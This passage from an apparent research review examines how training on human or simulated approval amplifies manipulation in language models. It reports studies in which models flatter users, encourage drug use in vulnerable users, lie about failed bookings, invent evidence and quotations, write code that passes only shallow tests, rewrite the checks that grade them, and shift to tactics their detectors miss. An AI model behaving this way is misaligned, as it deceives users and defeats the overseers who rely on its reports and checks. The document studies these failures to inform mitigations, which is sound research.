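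Cheng and You found that both large and small models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the claimed impact of a proposal. They did not report how much of the evidence was true, so their experiment shows that persuasion increased but not whether any dishonest tactic became more common.

### Tactics the starting model hardly showed

The Old Bailey prosecutors were already inventing about one fact per game before training, so training had existing behaviour to reinforce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a model that rarely did what the reward would favour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning and safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users were played by the same kind of model or, in one setting,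 by GPT-4o-mini.

In the first of four settings, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use. In the second, users were undecided about trying something harmful and asked for advice. In the third, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, except that it gave some poor advice to undecided users and had a strong tendency to agree with users' politics. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, leaving out the risks when it gave advice, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training.

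These results are harder for the sharpening view to explain than the courtroom ones, because most of the tactics seemed to be absent before training. Williams and colleagues had expected safety training to be a bigger obstacle, since their method found new behaviour only by random sampling. They suspect that the method amplified slight differences among acceptable replies. For example, a reply that discouraged drug use slightly less would get a better rating, and the next round would start from there. This is the gradual route described earlier, which doesn't depend on any single rare sample.

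The starting model may still have encouraged drug use once in a thousand replies, often enough for training to reinforce but too rarely to show up in a typical before-and-after comparison. Either way, the experiment shows that a model's good behavior in ordinary use does not reliably predict how it may behave after a few rounds of feedback.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

Because most people who confess a drug problem would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which only 2% of the simulated users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It distinguished them by background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other cues also worked.

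A tactic's base rate can therefore be close to zero on most prompts and high on a few. If the model used harmful encouragement with every vulnerable user and nobody else, a sample of 1,000 conversations from this population would contain about 20 cases, but a test set without such users would contain none. Indeed, the trained model scored no worse than the starting model on two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test.

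In the *Levers* experiments, which measured how real people respond, knowing a person's profile added little to a model's persuasiveness. This seems to conflict with the result from Williams and colleagues, but they built the difference between users into their simulation. Their result shows that a model can learn to find and use such a difference through training if it exists. How large the difference is among real people remains open.

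Paid annotators are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. That protection largely disappears when annotators chat with the model, or when the company trains on ratings from its users.

The tactics were familiar ones that a dishonest travel agent might use, but they were not easy to remove. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether the weather was right for a trip to New York. The filter caught the lies, but the second tactic sounds like advice and passed more easily.

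Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when that required misreading the situation. This resembles how people behave, as the persona account would predict. Someone checking the reasoning for an admission of manipulation would therefore usually find stated good intentions instead.

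The conversations in these experiments lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten, but this was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than the short version. The experiments therefore did not test long deceptions such as the six-turn swindle in the earlier example.

### When people are the judges

Simulated raters are cheap and can work without breaks, but they may make different errors from people. Wen and colleagues used people to test their models, but not to train them. They started with two models of about seven billion parameters each. One was Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The other was a coding model, which they fine-tuned on correct solutions to programming problems.

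For the questions, the reward came from a reward model, fitted in one version to judgements of such arguments and in another to general preferences from ChatbotArena. For the programs, a solution was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each. Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage at hand, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

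| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. The last two columns compare the two versions of each model only on problems that both got wrong, so they show that the trained models' errors had become harder to catch.

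At least one of the tactics existed before training. The starting question-answering model already invented quotations, but they were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it still invented quotations, but they supported its answer and its argument was coherent. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote for them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the starting model's program. Training could have improved the quotations by selecting from the varied fabrications the model already produced, as selecting among drafts made conversations more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments.

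Other researchers, one of whom had co-led the simulated-user study, later examined the code and found that the training was less ordinary than it seemed. The stories behind the questions averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482, so the model usually lacked the part it needed and could do little but guess and make its guess sound good. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only how the guess sounded. The starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

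These researchers then repeated one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model, and gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and made it argue before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from below 50% to about 70%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy rose much less but did not fall. The missing text therefore mattered, but it may not have been the only cause of the original result.

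The original researchers replied that many training systems shorten long texts and that they withheld the story to imitate judges who have no time to read it. They accepted that people could disagree about how unintended the misleading behaviour was. The critics do not dispute the general danger of training on human approval, but they doubt that the experiment measured how large that danger is in ordinary training.

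The repaired experiment compared reward with accuracy and involved no human judges. The improved model was still wrong almost 30% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those errors were. For programming, the critics found that the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training and would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the effect.

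Reward gaps can explain both versions. When a model has no access to the truth, its answers differ mainly in how they sound, so training can select on little else. When the model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, accuracy earns more reward. The human results are therefore best read as showing what happens when training rewards persuasive form almost exclusively. That training led people who had the passage in front of them to accept many more false answers.

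### A case in production

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that was shaped partly by ratings from real users. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

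OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the tendency toward sycophancy was already present, and the update removed part of what held it back. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

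The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small group of users. This was to be expected, because the model had learned to win approval and the trial measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

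People who find sharpening reassuring can point out that flattery is one of the oldest tactics, that users recognised it and that OpenAI reversed the update within days. People who find it alarming can answer that the model did not need to learn a new tactic, and that users recognised the flattery only after release, when the product had 500 million weekly users. Both descriptions are accurate. The episode is the best evidence that ratings from real people can help make a model more flattering, but OpenAI published no rates of flattery before and after the update. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

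### What "present at the start" means

Every tactic in these cases, such as inventing evidence, concealing problems or flattering, is one that people use on one another. The reassuring reading predicts this, but the measurements were biased towards this result because the researchers mostly counted tactics they already had names for. Wei and colleagues' list of 42 tactics, for example, builds on earlier classifications of persuasion. A tactic that no one had described could have raised the juror's belief without being counted.

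It is also unclear which model should count as the starting point. The Old Bailey prosecutors, the simulated users' chatbot and Cheng and You's persuader had all been through instruction tuning before the experiments began, and usually some preference training too. Part of the prosecutors' initial habit of inventing evidence may therefore come from earlier raters rather than from human text. Conversely, safety training may have suppressed behavior learned from human text. Llama's pretraining data contains many conversations in which one person eggs another on, and safety training may have made such replies rare without removing the model's ability to write them. When simulated users rewarded encouragement, reinforcement learning may simply have reversed that suppression.

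The same training run could then count as discovery compared with the safety-trained model and as sharpening compared with the pretrained one. To tell discovery from sharpening, researchers would have to sample both models many times on the same prompts before training for approval. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model had only been pretrained and then fine-tuned on examples before its approval training, so it comes closest to a clean starting point, and it was already inventing quotations at that stage.

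## What follows for data filtering and reward design

If training for approval mostly amplifies tactics that the starting model already uses, a developer can make a tactic rarer before training or less rewarding during it. The tilt formula puts both remedies on the same scale:

log odds after training = log odds before training + (reward gap)/β.

Data filtering lowers the first term on the right, and reward design lowers the second. (Raising β also shrinks the second term, but it holds back everything else the model might learn.)

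### What a lower base rate buys

On the sharpening view, if filtering keeps a tactic from ever appearing, training has nothing to amplify. A filter that only makes the tactic rarer protects less than one might expect. In the running example, 1% of answers contain an invented guidebook quotation, these answers earn 5β more reward than the rest, and training raises their share to 60%. If filtering cuts the initial share to 0.1%, the odds before training are 1 to 999. Training still multiplies those odds by 148, so about 13% of answers end up with an invented quotation.

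A tenfold cut in a rare tactic's base rate lowers its log odds by about 2.3, so widening the reward gap by 2.3β cancels the cut. With a β of 0.1, that is about 0.23 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would undo the filtering if they preferred the quotation 67% of the time instead of 62%.

The cut also does little to keep the tactic from turning up during training. In a training step that draws 8,000 answers, about eight would still contain an invented quotation, so training could start reinforcing the tactic immediately.

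### Why facts are easier to filter than persuasion

Filtering has worked well on narrow technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored at about chance level on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

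The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as safeguards added after pretraining did. Reinforcement learning should be even less likely to restore the knowledge, because a reward doesn't contain the missing facts.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) had similar success with medical knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew, and the largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount of medicine.

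Text about biology and medicine is easy to find because those fields have their own vocabulary. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, notes that keyword filters can remove specific facts, while removing abstract concepts or viewpoints requires a trained classifier. Such classifiers are becoming easier to build, but they would have trouble with persuasion because it occurs in so many kinds of writing. Novels contain liars, and advocates choose the facts that suit their case. A friend's encouragement may use the same words as a flatterer's, and a guide to spotting swindlers has to quote them.

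Suppose 1% of documents are manipulative, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 85% of the documents it removes will be harmless, and many of them will be the condolences, compliments and arguments that a helpful assistant needs to learn from.

Even a perfect classifier might not remove the tactic. An invented quotation has the same form as a real one, so a model trained only on real quotations would still learn that an answer about a city can quote a guidebook. If it hadn't learned the guidebook's text, it could invent a quotation.

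Flattery is even harder to filter out, because the user supplies the content. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, if a user wrongly says that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu, a model can agree by repeating the claim.

### Whether a model needs to understand manipulation to avoid it

Removing bad examples can also make a model harder to train well. O'Brien et al. discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

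O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents but not for propensities, which a model can exhibit without knowing anything precise. If they are right, this counts against filtering as a way to protect raters, since bluffing and flattery are propensities. Filtering might also weaken models that act as raters, because a reward model built on a network that has never read about a swindle might be worse at recognising one.

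*Alignment Pretraining* reports a test that is closer to persuasion. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, some involving deception or sycophancy. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, which discarded about 9% of the pretraining data, reduced that rate to 31%. Keeping the discussion and adding synthetic stories of AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%.

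So filtering had some effect on a propensity, improving the log odds by about 0.6, but adding good examples improved them by about 2.1. If these choices behaved like a tactic in the tilt formula, a reward gap of 2.1β in favor of the bad actions would cancel even the larger improvement. That improvement did persist through instruction tuning and preference training, but neither stage rewarded the bad actions, whereas raters who can be fooled would.

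One result also fits the idea that exposure can help. A model given extra stories of AI misbehaviour chose the bad action more often after pretraining, but less often than the unfiltered model after later training. Other ways of adding such stories caused a lasting increase in bad choices, so adding bad examples does not reliably help.

### Cheating that came in with the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect than pretraining data because there is much less of it. It may also matter more for some tactics, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

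In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced an exploit from such data through reinforcement learning. Their task is based on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. The model receives one file that states the puzzle and another that checks the solution, and it returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the check so that anything passes. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the check and separately recorded whether its arithmetic was right.

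Eight open models were first trained directly on this reward, and two learned to cheat. The other six were then fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning was repeated. The fine-tuning data included every solution that passed the check, as developers' data often does, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. All six models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 85% of problems when it sampled its answers and on 96% when it always took the most likely token, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated.

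When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is the best evidence here that filtering can stop a tactic from being amplified. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, so the filter only had to remove what the new data would have added. Filtering would not have helped with the two models that learned to cheat without that fine-tuning. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the target to a number it could reach and left the check unaltered.

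Partial filtering worked less consistently. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every share, though lower shares delayed this. The two Qwen models ended up cheating about 19% and 40% of the time with the 5% share, and 45–52% of the time with the higher shares.

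The equivalent mistake with raters would be to collect example answers and keep the ones people approved of, including those whose invented quotations had fooled someone. Khalifa and colleagues could find every cheat by checking the arithmetic, but a company cleaning its example answers would have to look up the quotations. Doing this for 15,000 answers is expensive but possible, and the company would only have to do it once.

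### Clean demonstrations that wore off

Wei and colleagues tried to give their Old Bailey prosecutors a better starting point. Their instructions listed all 42 persuasion tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 games in which their auditor had found no forbidden tactic. These games came either from the prosecutor model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

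| Change to the starting model | Fall in misaligned tactics per game, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |

The improvement faded once training rewarded the prosecutors only for persuading the juror. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others at the same stage, but all soon went back to forbidden tactics. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before they used it.

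This is unsurprising given the tilt formula, because cutting a tactic's odds by 45% lowers its log odds by only 0.6, and the demonstrations did not change the reward gap.

### What a clean audit can rule out

A developer who samples the starting model and trains only if a tactic never appears could miss a tactic that training would make common. If 1,000 answers contain no invented quotations, the base rate could still be about 0.3%, the highest rate at which a sample of that size would contain none at least 5% of the time. With a reward gap of 5β, training would raise a 0.3% rate to about 31%. To be equally confident that the rate would stay below 1% after training, the developer would need about 44,000 answers with no invented quotations.

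These figures assume that the audit catches every case. If it catches only half, the base rate could be 0.6% and the rate after training could be 47%.

An audit of ordinary conversations can also miss harm to rare types of user. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, 1,000 conversations with no harmful encouragement would include only about 20 with vulnerable users. The model could still be giving harmful encouragement to up to 14% of vulnerable users, and a reward gap of 5β would raise that rate to 96%. Auditors therefore learn more from prompts where a tactic would be rewarded than from a larger sample of ordinary prompts.

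Developers can also measure the reward gap for a tactic that never appeared in their samples by telling a model to use it, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement. The base rate of invented quotations hardly matters if they earn no more than honest answers, but if they earn 5β more, even a sample with almost none offers little reassurance.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

The reward can be changed directly by subtracting a penalty λ from every answer that uses the tactic. The weight of such an answer then falls from exp(r/β) to exp((r − λ)/β). As before, m₁ is the average weight of answers that use the tactic and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β) and leaves m₀ unchanged. Because the tactic spreads only if its average weight is the higher of the two, its rate stays where it started when

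m₁ · exp(−λ/β) = m₀,

which gives

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀ to begin with, no penalty is needed.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop the tactic from becoming more common, this penalty stays closest in KL divergence to the result of training without a penalty. It lowers the probability of every answer that uses the tactic by the same factor, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good answers.

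In the running example, m₁ is e⁵ and m₀ is 1, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 5β, which is the whole reward gap. A penalty half that size leaves a gap of 2.5β, and the invented quotation still grows from 1% of answers to about 11%.

The average reward gap can be much smaller than the penalty needed when some examples of a tactic work far better than others. For example, if nine in ten invented quotations are clumsy and earn the same as an honest answer, while the tenth is convincing and earns 5β more, the average gap is 0.5β. But m₁ is about 15.7, so the smallest sufficient penalty is about 2.8β. A penalty equal to the average gap would let the tactic grow to almost 9%.

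Even the right penalty controls only how often the tactic appears. In this example, it would keep invented quotations at 1% of answers, but the share of them that are convincing would rise from 10% to 94%, so raters would be fooled much more often.

Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate steady. A steady average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose the tactic starts at 1% on every prompt but has a reward advantage of 10β on only 2% of them. A shared penalty of about 5.4β would keep the overall rate at 1%, but the tactic would almost disappear from most prompts and rise to about 50% on the few where it has the advantage. If those prompts came from vulnerable users, about half the answers to them would be manipulative even though the average had not changed.

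A penalty for sycophancy should apply only when the user is wrong. Otherwise the model would lose reward for agreeing with a user who correctly says that Vanuatu's capital is Port Vila. The developer therefore needs to know which prompts contain a mistake, and those mistakes are much of what the raters failed to notice.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N then selected less sycophantic answers.

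### What penalties achieved, and what they cost

Wei and colleagues penalised their prosecutors by 0.3 for each of the 11 misaligned tactics that the auditor found in a game. The penalty was large, because even a perfect performance against the stubborn juror could score only about 0.9 for persuasion. After 200 training steps, the penalty had reduced the number of misaligned tactics per game by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B.

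The prosecutors' effect on the juror's belief also grew less, by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% after 100 steps without a penalty and with simpler instructions. Some of this reduction is desirable, because part of the gain without a penalty came from invented evidence. But Wei and colleagues also think the models explored too few effective honest tactics.

The demonstrations were more useful when training included a penalty; without one, their effect had worn off. With the penalty, prosecutors that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean games cut their misaligned tactics by 72% and 61%, and their persuasiveness grew by 31% and 49%. The demonstrations may have made good honest arguments more common at the start, so training could reinforce them when the penalty removed the advantage of dishonest ones. The prosecutors' own clean games gave little lasting benefit, perhaps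 because they contained only arguments the models already made.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's conclusion, more than it reduced distortions such as inventing evidence. This may be partly because it counted each kind of tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor that had already invented one fact could invent five more without increasing its penalty. Penalizing each false claim would remove that incentive.

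The tilt formula predicts a much larger effect. At the β of 0.01 that Wei and colleagues used, the penalty was 30β, enough to divide a tactic's odds by about ten trillion. The survival of so many tactics suggests that 200 steps fell far short of the formula's optimum, unless those tactics still gained more reward than the penalty took away.

Countdown-Code had the advantage of a nearly perfect detector, because a program can compare the files and find any change to the check or the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a reward of 1. All three brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Warnings in the prompt suppressed cheating faster but badly damaged the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

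Even with the largest of these penalties, cheating earned a reward of 0.25 and an honest failure earned 0, so the model still got more reward by cheating on puzzles it couldn't solve. A rater who marks down an invented quotation but gives "I don't know" the lowest score creates the same incentive.

### Why better detection by the model didn't help

The Old Bailey prosecutors had become worse at recognising their own fabrications during training, so it seemed possible that improving this ability would make them invent less. Wei and colleagues added a second training objective, judging whether claims matched the evidence. The examples included real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, honest paraphrases, and fabrications from earlier games. The models became almost perfect at this test but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

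The penalty had the opposite effect, making the prosecutors use fewer misaligned tactics without making them much better at spotting fabrications. This is expected if the reward gap drives the behaviour, because the juror rewarded an invented note equally whether or not the prosecutor could tell it was invented. Developers therefore may not be able to solve the problem by making a model more knowledgeable or more self-aware. The extra training might still make probes for deception more reliable, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

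### How a detector gets exploited

A penalty applies only to what its detector finds. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented quotations, and the penalty exactly cancels their reward gap of 5β. The undetected tenth, which appear in 0.1% of answers before training, keep the full gap. After training, invented quotations appear in about 14% of answers. Even an infinite penalty would only reduce that to about 13%, the same as if a filter had removed nine-tenths of invented quotations from the starting model.

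The true rate of invented quotations has risen fourteenfold, but the developer may not notice. The detector would have found them in 0.9% of answers before training and would find them in 0.8% afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is especially hard to detect, because a user may only imply a belief and an answer may endorse it by leaving things out. Training against a detector then favours the forms of agreement it tends to miss. Similarly, the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' work switched to tactics that their filter missed.

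Wei and colleagues used the same model as juror, auditor and the penalty's detector. Some of the reported improvement could therefore be dishonesty that this model doesn't recognise. Doctoral students who reviewed its verdicts agreed with 91% of those on the six most common misaligned tactics, but the penalised models in their sample had trained for only 100 steps, and the main results come from 200. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the results with a second detector, or a group of human readers, that had no part in the training.

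### Removing the reward gap at its source

Changing the judgements that reward manipulation is better than penalising individual tactics. Penalties will appeal to someone who finds sharpening reassuring, because a developer can list familiar tactics and penalise each one. But on the alarming reading, a list is a weak defence, since any tactic or variation it misses needs only a small advantage to spread.

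Better-informed raters are the most direct way to do this. In the earlier example, raters who checked half of their comparisons gave the invented quotation a negative reward gap, and training almost eliminated such quotations. Checking also works against tactics that nobody has listed. A rater who looks up the capital of Vanuatu will reject Luganville whether the answer relies on an invented quotation, a compliment or something new.

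Independent raters may also help, if Shapira and colleagues are right that sycophancy is worse when users rate the answers to their own prompts. Suppose people who wrongly believe that Luganville is the capital choose an answer that agrees with them over a correct one in 80% of comparisons, while everyone else chooses it in 20%. If only believers rate the answers to their own questions, the reward gap is about 1.4 points. With a β of 0.1, that is enough to raise the share of agreeing answers from 1% to nearly 100%. If other people rate the answers and one in five shares the mistake, raters choose the agreeing answer in only 32% of comparisons, and training makes it rarer.

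Independent raters help much less against a popular misconception. If three in five raters share the mistake, the answer that agrees with it wins 56% of comparisons and grows from 1% to about 10%. This is a realistic concern, because Jain and colleagues' participants often misjudged the same sentences. Independence also wouldn't stop raters from preferring an answer because it spares the user embarrassment. A company could test the conjecture fairly cheaply by having the users and a separate group rate the same answers, then comparing the reward gaps.

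Shapira and colleagues also see their analysis as a reason to replace human preferences with written rules or other models. This would avoid a human rater's wish to be agreeable but introduce other errors, as the juror that accepted surveillance video in a historical trial illustrates. A model rater needs access to the evidence as much as a human rater does.

None of these changes helps much with questions where there is no fact to look up, such as whether to leave a job. For those questions, penalising recognisable tactics may be the best available tool, even though the detector will miss some of them.

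## What follows for the strength of the KL penalty

If the starting model writes much as people do, a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to it should keep manipulation human-like and rare, but it does least to discourage the tactics that people often use on one another. The penalty for amplifying a tactic is smaller the more often the starting model uses it. Anyone who finds sharpening reassuring may see raising β as a natural way to protect raters, but those common tactics would still be the easiest to amplify.

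### What it costs to make a tactic common

Suppose the starting model uses a tactic in a share p of its answers, and training raises that share to q without changing anything else. Each answer that uses the tactic becomes q/p times as likely, and every other answer becomes (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as likely. The divergence is the average log of these factors over the trained model's answers:

KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

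When the model uses the tactic every time, q is 1, the second term vanishes, and the cost is log(1/p).

| Base rate | Nats to reach 60% of answers | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 13.8 |

Training can easily produce this much divergence. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) took a one-billion-parameter model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts from examples, and trained it further against a reward model fitted to preferences. With a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model reached 9.2, presumably in nats. That would be enough for the trained model to use a tactic in every answer if the starting model used it once in 10,000. Without a penalty, the divergence reached 192.6, and a judge model rated the summaries better than human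 ones only 7.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% with the penalty.

The penalty clearly helped, but it still allowed enough divergence for the model to invent a quotation. The divergence doesn't necessarily reflect manipulation, since every change the model makes adds to it, including changes in length and tone. A large divergence also doesn't prove harm. Xu and colleagues also made the reward model more pessimistic by training it to give lower scores to high-scoring answers, as far as the preference data allowed. With that reward model and no penalty, the divergence was 114 and the win rate was 40.8%, slightly better than the best result with a penalty.

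No single KL divergence marks the limit of safety. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training runs on three sizes of the same model family, with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. At similar divergences, the middle-sized model had severely over-optimised its reward, while the smaller and larger models had not collapsed.

A developer could choose a much tighter limit, but the model would then gain less reward. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during RLHF. Cutting the divergence from 10 nats to 2.5 would then halve the gain in reward. Even 2.5 nats would be enough to take the invented guidebook quotation from 1% of answers to 60%.

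### Where the penalty works best

The starting model would write the ten-word trick imagined earlier once in 10^30 answers. Training it to use the trick in every answer would require a KL divergence of 69 nats, compared with 4.6 for the invented quotation. The penalty therefore protects best against exploits that the starting model almost never produces. But on the sharpening view, training will mostly amplify tactics that are already common, and the penalty does little to stop those.

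In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show the KL penalty working against a strange exploit. They trained small instruction-tuned models on grade-school mathematics, with another small model judging the answers. The judge saw the correct answer, but without a penalty the models learned to fool it with surplus brackets and new HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. When a program checked the answers instead, the same model reached about 72–73% with or without the penalty.

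Ackermann and colleagues raised accuracy with the same judge to 67.8% by replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the model would change its score a lot. The method is suited to preventing fragile tricks such as surplus brackets, but they warn that it could favour a peak that is broad and wrong. Flattery may form such a peak, since a rater who likes it in one wording will probably like it in many others.

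### What a larger β gives up

Doubling β halves every reward gap measured in units of β. The invented quotation's gap falls from 5β to 2.5 times the new β, so training raises its share to about 11% instead of 60%. But doubling β also limits how much training increases behaviour the developer wants. In the earlier example of a model admitting that it doesn't know Vanuatu's capital, a gap of 2β raised such admissions from 5% of answers to 28%. With β doubled, they reach only 12.5%.

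The developer would need about seven times the original β to keep the invented quotation below 2%, and admissions of ignorance would then rise only from 5% to 6.5%. No value of β can suppress the invented quotation without also holding back the admissions, because β divides both reward gaps by the same number. Deducting reward from answers with invented quotations avoids this problem if a detector can find them.

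Some training methods weaken the penalty without changing β. Ackermann and colleagues examined reference resets. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and the developer periodically replaces that reference with the current model. In theory, if each round reaches its optimum, several rounds give the same result as a single round with β divided by the number of rounds. Two rounds would take the quotation from 1% to 60% and then to 99.6%, although β is the same in both. Developers have a reason to use resets anyway, because resets raised a model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% in one summarisation test.

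The nominal β can also mislead because of how programmers implement the penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies one way of calculating the training update that does not enforce the penalty at all. Developers therefore need to measure the divergence itself, which Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, says researchers follow closely. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the divergence of the ideal result cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. In the quotation example, the gain is about 2.9β, so the ceiling is about 2.9 nats, and the divergence is 2.1 nats. If a run exceeds its ceiling, its penalty is larger than its gain in reward.

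A low average KL divergence can hide a tactic that appears on only a few prompts. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and training makes a manipulative tactic appear in 100% of the answers they receive, up from 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats on their prompts but only 0.09 nats averaged over all prompts.

### Rewards with extreme errors

So far, the invented quotation has had a modest, fixed advantage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be enormous. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error and asks whether a KL penalty can keep training from optimizing for the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The probability of a large error falls at least as fast as some exponential if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

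Suppose errors larger than t points have a probability of 1/t² under the starting model, which is a heavy tail. An error above 1,000 points then occurs once in a million answers. A model that makes such an error in 1% of its answers gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the starting model. It could gain as much from errors above 100,000 points in one answer out of 10,000, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. Ever rarer and larger errors can bring the divergence towards zero for the same gain. If the probability fell as e^−t instead, which is a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in either case.

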